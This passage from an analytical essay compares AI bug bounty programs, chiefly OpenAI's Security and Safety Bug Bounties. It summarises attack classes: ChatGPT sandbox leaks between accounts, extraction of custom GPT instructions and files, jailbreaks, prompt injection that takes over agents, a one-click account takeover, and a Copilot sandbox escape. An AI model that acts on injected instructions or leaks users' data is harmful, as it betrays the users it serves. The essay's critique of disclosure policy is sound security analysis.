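There is little sign of this in the first leak. Check Point's researchers had to run code in the container to learn what it could reach, and they show an ordinary attempt to connect to the internet failing. But OpenAI's internal folder and the file lists that fascinated Figueroa play no part in their account. Even if OpenAI had hidden every folder, the route would still have been open to any program that tried it. OpenAI could have prevented such experiments only by giving up the feature, which runs users' code.

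His reasoning fits the leak between accounts better. The container needs the address of the package service and a login to install anything. In January Willison had asked ChatGPT to explore its environment and work out how the installations were possible, and its report included both, with the password masked. Anyone could find the service this way. It was an obvious place to start for a researcher looking for something that two separate containers had in common. There is no evidence that Check Point's researchers got the idea from Willison, but they could have found the service in the same way.

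This also makes the 2023 assurance that the sandbox held nothing sensitive look dated. A login for fetching public software would have been harmless if the containers could only fetch, but they could also leave information behind for other accounts.

Even here, secrecy would have been poor protection. Code that installs packages must be able to find the service, so a user who can run code can find it too. The remedy was to separate the accounts properly, which OpenAI could do without hiding any files from users.

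OpenAI's exclusion for code run inside the sandbox therefore still makes sense, since neither leak turned Figueroa's file listings into a vulnerability. The rule is less helpful on what does count, because the only evidence OpenAI asks for is proof that code ran outside the sandbox, and Check Point's researchers could read other people's data without running code there. OpenAI closed both leaks anyway, so in practice it was protecting against more than its markers could detect. A researcher who thought the markers fully defined an escape could have found either leak and decided it wasn't worth reporting.

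## Which model behaviors earn a bounty

OpenAI had two reasons for not paying for findings like Figueroa's. The first was that running code in the sandbox is an intended feature. The second was that, in 2023, OpenAI excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses from its bounty program. It did so because model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to the program rules quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. OpenAI added that these problems often take substantial research, and asked people to report them through a separate form. It would still pay if a report also showed a "directly verifiable security impact" on a product in the program.

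### Discrete bugs and direct fixes

OpenAI claimed that model safety problems aren't discrete and that nobody can fix them directly. It also assumed that a bounty can't handle such problems.

Both claims are largely true of jailbreaks. Suppose fifty people each submit a different prompt that gets ChatGPT to explain something it should refuse to explain. The prompts may exploit one weakness or several, and reading them won't show which. OpenAI can train the model to refuse all fifty, but another wording may still work, and the training may also make the model refuse harmless questions.

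Some jailbreaks are more like ordinary bugs. *0DIN Expands* (Eddings, 2026) describes a jailbreak that works on only one kind of forbidden content as "a tuning artifact", which the vendor can patch and then forget. By OpenAI's reasoning these would be the best jailbreaks to pay for, yet 0DIN has stopped buying them. Since March 2026 it has required a jailbreak to work on at least two kinds of content, because a broad one suggests a deeper weakness that is harder to patch. Companies therefore most need to hear about the jailbreaks that least resemble a discrete bug.

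OpenAI's own conduct is the best evidence against its assumption about bounties. In July OpenAI (2026) made a temporary private bounty on biological risks ongoing and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. A universal jailbreak is one that works generally instead of on a single question. OpenAI sets the challenge in advance, so it can tell whether someone has succeeded without working out how many bugs they found. A successful attack is useful even without a quick fix, because it is evidence of how far to trust the safeguards.

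The 2023 argument hardly applies to a knowledge file that a user can download. The download works only when the builder has switched on Code Interpreter, and a problem that depends on one setting is clearly discrete. It also has direct fixes, such as keeping the file out of the container, and OpenAI had already tried blocking the downloads. If OpenAI declines to pay for reports of this problem, it must regard the download as intended.

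A custom GPT's instructions are closer to a jailbreak, since OpenAI can't reliably stop the model from repeating them.

### The Safety Bug Bounty

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI opened a second public program for reports of serious misuse and safety problems that would not count as security flaws in the first (OpenAI, 2026). It covers some of what the first program had excluded. The first program continues as the Security Bug Bounty, and the two teams can pass reports to each other.

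OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty mainly covers agents, which are AI products that take actions for a user, such as browsing websites or sending email. The first category listed is third-party prompt injection. To qualify, an attacker's text must take over a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, and the attack must work at least 50% of the time.

The threshold has a practical use. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it work at least once in n attempts is

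1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a reported attack works half the time, an OpenAI employee who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work. If it works 10% of the time, the chance is only 41%, so the employee might well dismiss a genuine report. But an attacker who sends that second attack to 20 people has an 88% chance of catching at least one of them, even though it falls far short of OpenAI's threshold. The rule is a better guide to how easily OpenAI can confirm an attack than to how dangerous the attack is.

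OpenAI will also pay if one of its agents does something forbidden at scale on OpenAI's own website, or takes another action that could plausibly cause material harm. Two further categories protect the company at least as much as its users. They cover exposure of OpenAI's proprietary information, including how its models reason, and evasion of its account controls, such as getting around a ban. A flaw that gives people unauthorized access to data or features belongs in the Security Bug Bounty.

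OpenAI still excludes jailbreaks, except in private campaigns like the one on biological risks. It gives mild examples, such as getting the model to be rude or to give out information that is easy to find with a search engine.

OpenAI may pay case by case for flaws outside these categories if there is a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". In 2023 it assumed that every safety problem failed this remediation test, but it now applies the test to each report. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes a blunter version from the rules, in which OpenAI says it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". Researchers must also use their own test accounts as the victims.

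The rewards are modest. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* says that OpenAI decides the amount, up to $7,500. Quinn writes in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that a few days after the launch, OpenAI had rewarded two reports, with an average reward of $500.

### Six cases under OpenAI's rules

OpenAI has stated its position on only some of the behaviors in Figueroa's story. The table marks the answers inferred from OpenAI's rules.

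| Behavior | Person harmed | Boundary crossed | Likely program | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code in one's own sandbox | Nobody | None | None; OpenAI excludes it by name | Whether the container holds anyone else's files |
| Reading a custom GPT's instructions | The builder | The builder's request for secrecy, which OpenAI does not enforce | None (inference) | Whether OpenAI would pay case by case if the instructions held something sensitive |
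| Downloading a custom GPT's files | The builder, and anyone the files describe | None that OpenAI promises when Code Interpreter is on | None (inference) | Whether getting around OpenAI's download block counts as access without permission |
| Jailbreak | Possibly third parties, if the content helps someone hurt them | The model's trained refusals | None that is public; a private campaign for some harms | How much harm would justify a case-by-case reward |
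| Third-party injection that leaks data | The user whose data leaks | The separation between the user's data and the attacker | Safety Bug Bounty, if it works at least half the time | Whether a conventional flaw behind the leak moves it to the Security Bug Bounty |
| Sandbox escape | Other users and OpenAI | The isolation around the container | Security Bug Bounty | What proof OpenAI accepts if data gets out but the code stays inside |

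The files are the hardest case. A researcher could argue that anyone who gets around OpenAI's download block is taking data without permission, and OpenAI could reply by pointing to its upload warning. OpenAI probably has the stronger argument, because it stated its intentions more clearly in the published warning than through a block it never explained to builders.

It is still a little odd that a researcher may earn a reward for getting OpenAI's secrets out of a model but probably won't for getting out a builder's. This will soon stop mattering for custom GPTs, which OpenAI is retiring, but the same issue could come up with plugins.

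### The price of a serious flaw

In October 2026, researchers at Parameter Labs found a flaw that OpenAI did reward. Goyal (2026) explains in *Do the Math* that an attacker could take over a ChatGPT account by sending its owner a link to a shared conversation. If the owner opened the link while signed in, the attacker's code could act as the owner on the site. The researchers confirmed that the code could list the victim's conversations, read one the victim had never shared, and send its contents to an outside server.

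Here the recipient was at risk, whereas the shared chat that Figueroa tested put the person who shared it at risk. The flaw was in the part of ChatGPT that displays small web pages, so the code never reached the Linux container, and OpenAI's markers for an escape would not have helped in judging the flaw.

OpenAI rated the report P1, the top grade on Bugcrowd's scale, and fixed the flaw on October 26, the same month the researchers found it. It paid $5,000, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, called "a bit cheap for a vulnerability this serious".

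He has a point. Control of a stranger's account with one click seems worth more than $5,000, a twentieth of the program's maximum reward. OpenAI had raised that maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. Still, $5,000 was generous by the program's usual standards, since its average security reward over three months earlier in the year had been $590.95.

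OpenAI soon raised its rates. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The base limit for exceptional findings is still $100,000, but bonuses can raise the total to $172,000. Researchers can earn some of the bonus money by sending a reliable demonstration of the flaw, which helps engineers isolate and fix it.

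OpenAI also promised to pay the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. Parameter Labs may therefore have received more than $5,000, though this is an inference from the dates. Goyal and Willison both wrote too early to know the final amount.

### What 0DIN and other companies buy

0DIN pays for some findings that OpenAI won't. 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak, $2,500 for escaping a model's code sandbox, $5,000 for slipping harmful or misleading material into the data a model uses or produces, and $15,000 for extracting a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A researcher who escaped ChatGPT's sandbox would earn much more from OpenAI. 0DIN may be the only buyer of jailbreaks that is open to the public.

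It grades jailbreaks with a formula, which Eddings gives as

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V and M are the shares of vendors and models affected, R is how well the jailbreak adapts to different kinds of forbidden content, and F is the quality of what the model produces. A jailbreak with perfect output (F = 1) that affects a tenth of vendors and a tenth of models and has an R of 0.2 scores 4.0. If V, M and R were all 0.8 and F stayed at 1, it would score 8.6.

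Figueroa's own findings would earn little at these prices. Listing the files in a container does not count as escaping it. 0DIN offers $100 for getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden text that guides it, which is close to what Figueroa did with the custom GPT. But 0DIN marks that category as not applicable for every model it lists.

0DIN is inconsistent about this. Its *AI Bug Bounty* lists the same kind of extraction among the $2,500 findings. It also lists a $5,000 bounty for extracting "RAG sources", the documents a system searches for material to use in its answers. Knowledge files fit that description fairly well, though 0DIN might decline a report about them because OpenAI tells builders that users can download these files.

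The day after OpenAI announced the Safety Bug Bounty, 0DIN began paying for flaws in agents too, across 29 products. It grades them by what the attacker can do (read private data, change it or run code) and by how much the victim has to do first. Attacks that need no action from the victim rank highest, and 0DIN pays nothing if the victim must paste the attacker's prompt into the agent. That rule would probably have ruled out the version of Check Point's first leak in which the victim copied a prompt from a website, but might not have ruled out the version with a malicious custom GPT.

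Google pays for much the same behaviors as OpenAI. The dedicated AI program it opened in October 2025 excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Yet Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists $15,000 for leaks of sensitive data and up to $20,000 for "rogue actions" in flagship products, and prompt injection is a common way to cause both. Google presumably pays for these results but not for the injection alone. Its $15,000 reward for a data leak is twice the maximum in OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty.

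TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported that Google still wants jailbreak reports, but through the feedback feature in each product. The rules in Google (2023) also excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools. OpenAI applies the same reasoning in its example of information that anyone could find with a search engine.

Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks, but only broad ones. In an earlier program, it gave participants access to an unreleased safety system and offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. By 2025 it was offering up to $25,000, according to Quinn. Like OpenAI's biological bounty, the program asked participants to beat a particular defense, so Anthropic didn't have to decide how much to pay for every odd thing a model might say.

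Like ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot assistant for office work runs code in a container. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) describes how a malicious document could let an attacker run code on the host machine and from there reach the victim's data. Microsoft paid $48,000. The escape was assigned a number in the CVE list, a public catalog of security flaws, and a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

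The catalog entry covers a flaw in cloud infrastructure that several Microsoft products shared. The report began with a prompt hidden in a document, but Microsoft handled the escape as conventional security work. The researchers also gained administrator rights inside the sandbox, which Rubrik Zero Labs considered of little use on their own. Microsoft fixed that weakness as well, about a month before the escape, but Rubrik Zero Labs mentions a reward only for the escape. This is close to OpenAI's rule, except that Microsoft evidently thought a weakness inside the container was worth fixing.

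### What a narrow scope leaves out

The case for a narrow scope has grown stronger as AI has made reports easier to write. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that a surge of AI-assisted submissions had overwhelmed some organizations, and that the Internet Bug Bounty program had stopped accepting new reports. If OpenAI paid for lists of sandbox files, its staff would take longer to reach a report like the one from Parameter Labs.

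The main objection concerns public disclosure. In 2023, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, objected to OpenAI's rule that researchers keep their reports confidential. She told TechTarget that issues OpenAI chose not to fix "could still pose a significant risk" and that the public should hear about them. Her argument is strongest for intended behavior, which a company has by definition chosen not to fix.

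OpenAI has since become more open about conventional flaws. In a November policy, OpenAI (2025) promised to agree on a disclosure timeline with the researcher once it had a fix or sufficient mitigation. Goyal published two days after the fix. But this procedure depends on OpenAI changing something, so it doesn't help with behavior that OpenAI means to keep.

Under the same policy, OpenAI doesn't assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks or other model behavior, and it generally doesn't assign them to flaws on its own servers. An escape from ChatGPT's container would probably get no number, although the equivalent escape at Microsoft has one. Anyone who used the CVE list to compare the two companies would think OpenAI's record was better than it is.

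Researchers can still report excluded flaws through OpenAI's separate channels for safety issues, or sell a jailbreak to 0DIN, which tries to notify the vendor. OpenAI's channels pay nothing and 0DIN pays little, so people who look for flaws for a living have reason to spend their time elsewhere.

OpenAI could answer much of Moussouris's objection, without paying for anything more, by publishing a list of the reports it turns away as intended behavior. The list could include a line on the risk to users, much as OpenAI already warns builders about knowledge files. Publishing a working jailbreak on biological risks could help someone make a weapon, so OpenAI has good reason to make participants in that program sign a nondisclosure agreement. But it could still say how many of them have succeeded.
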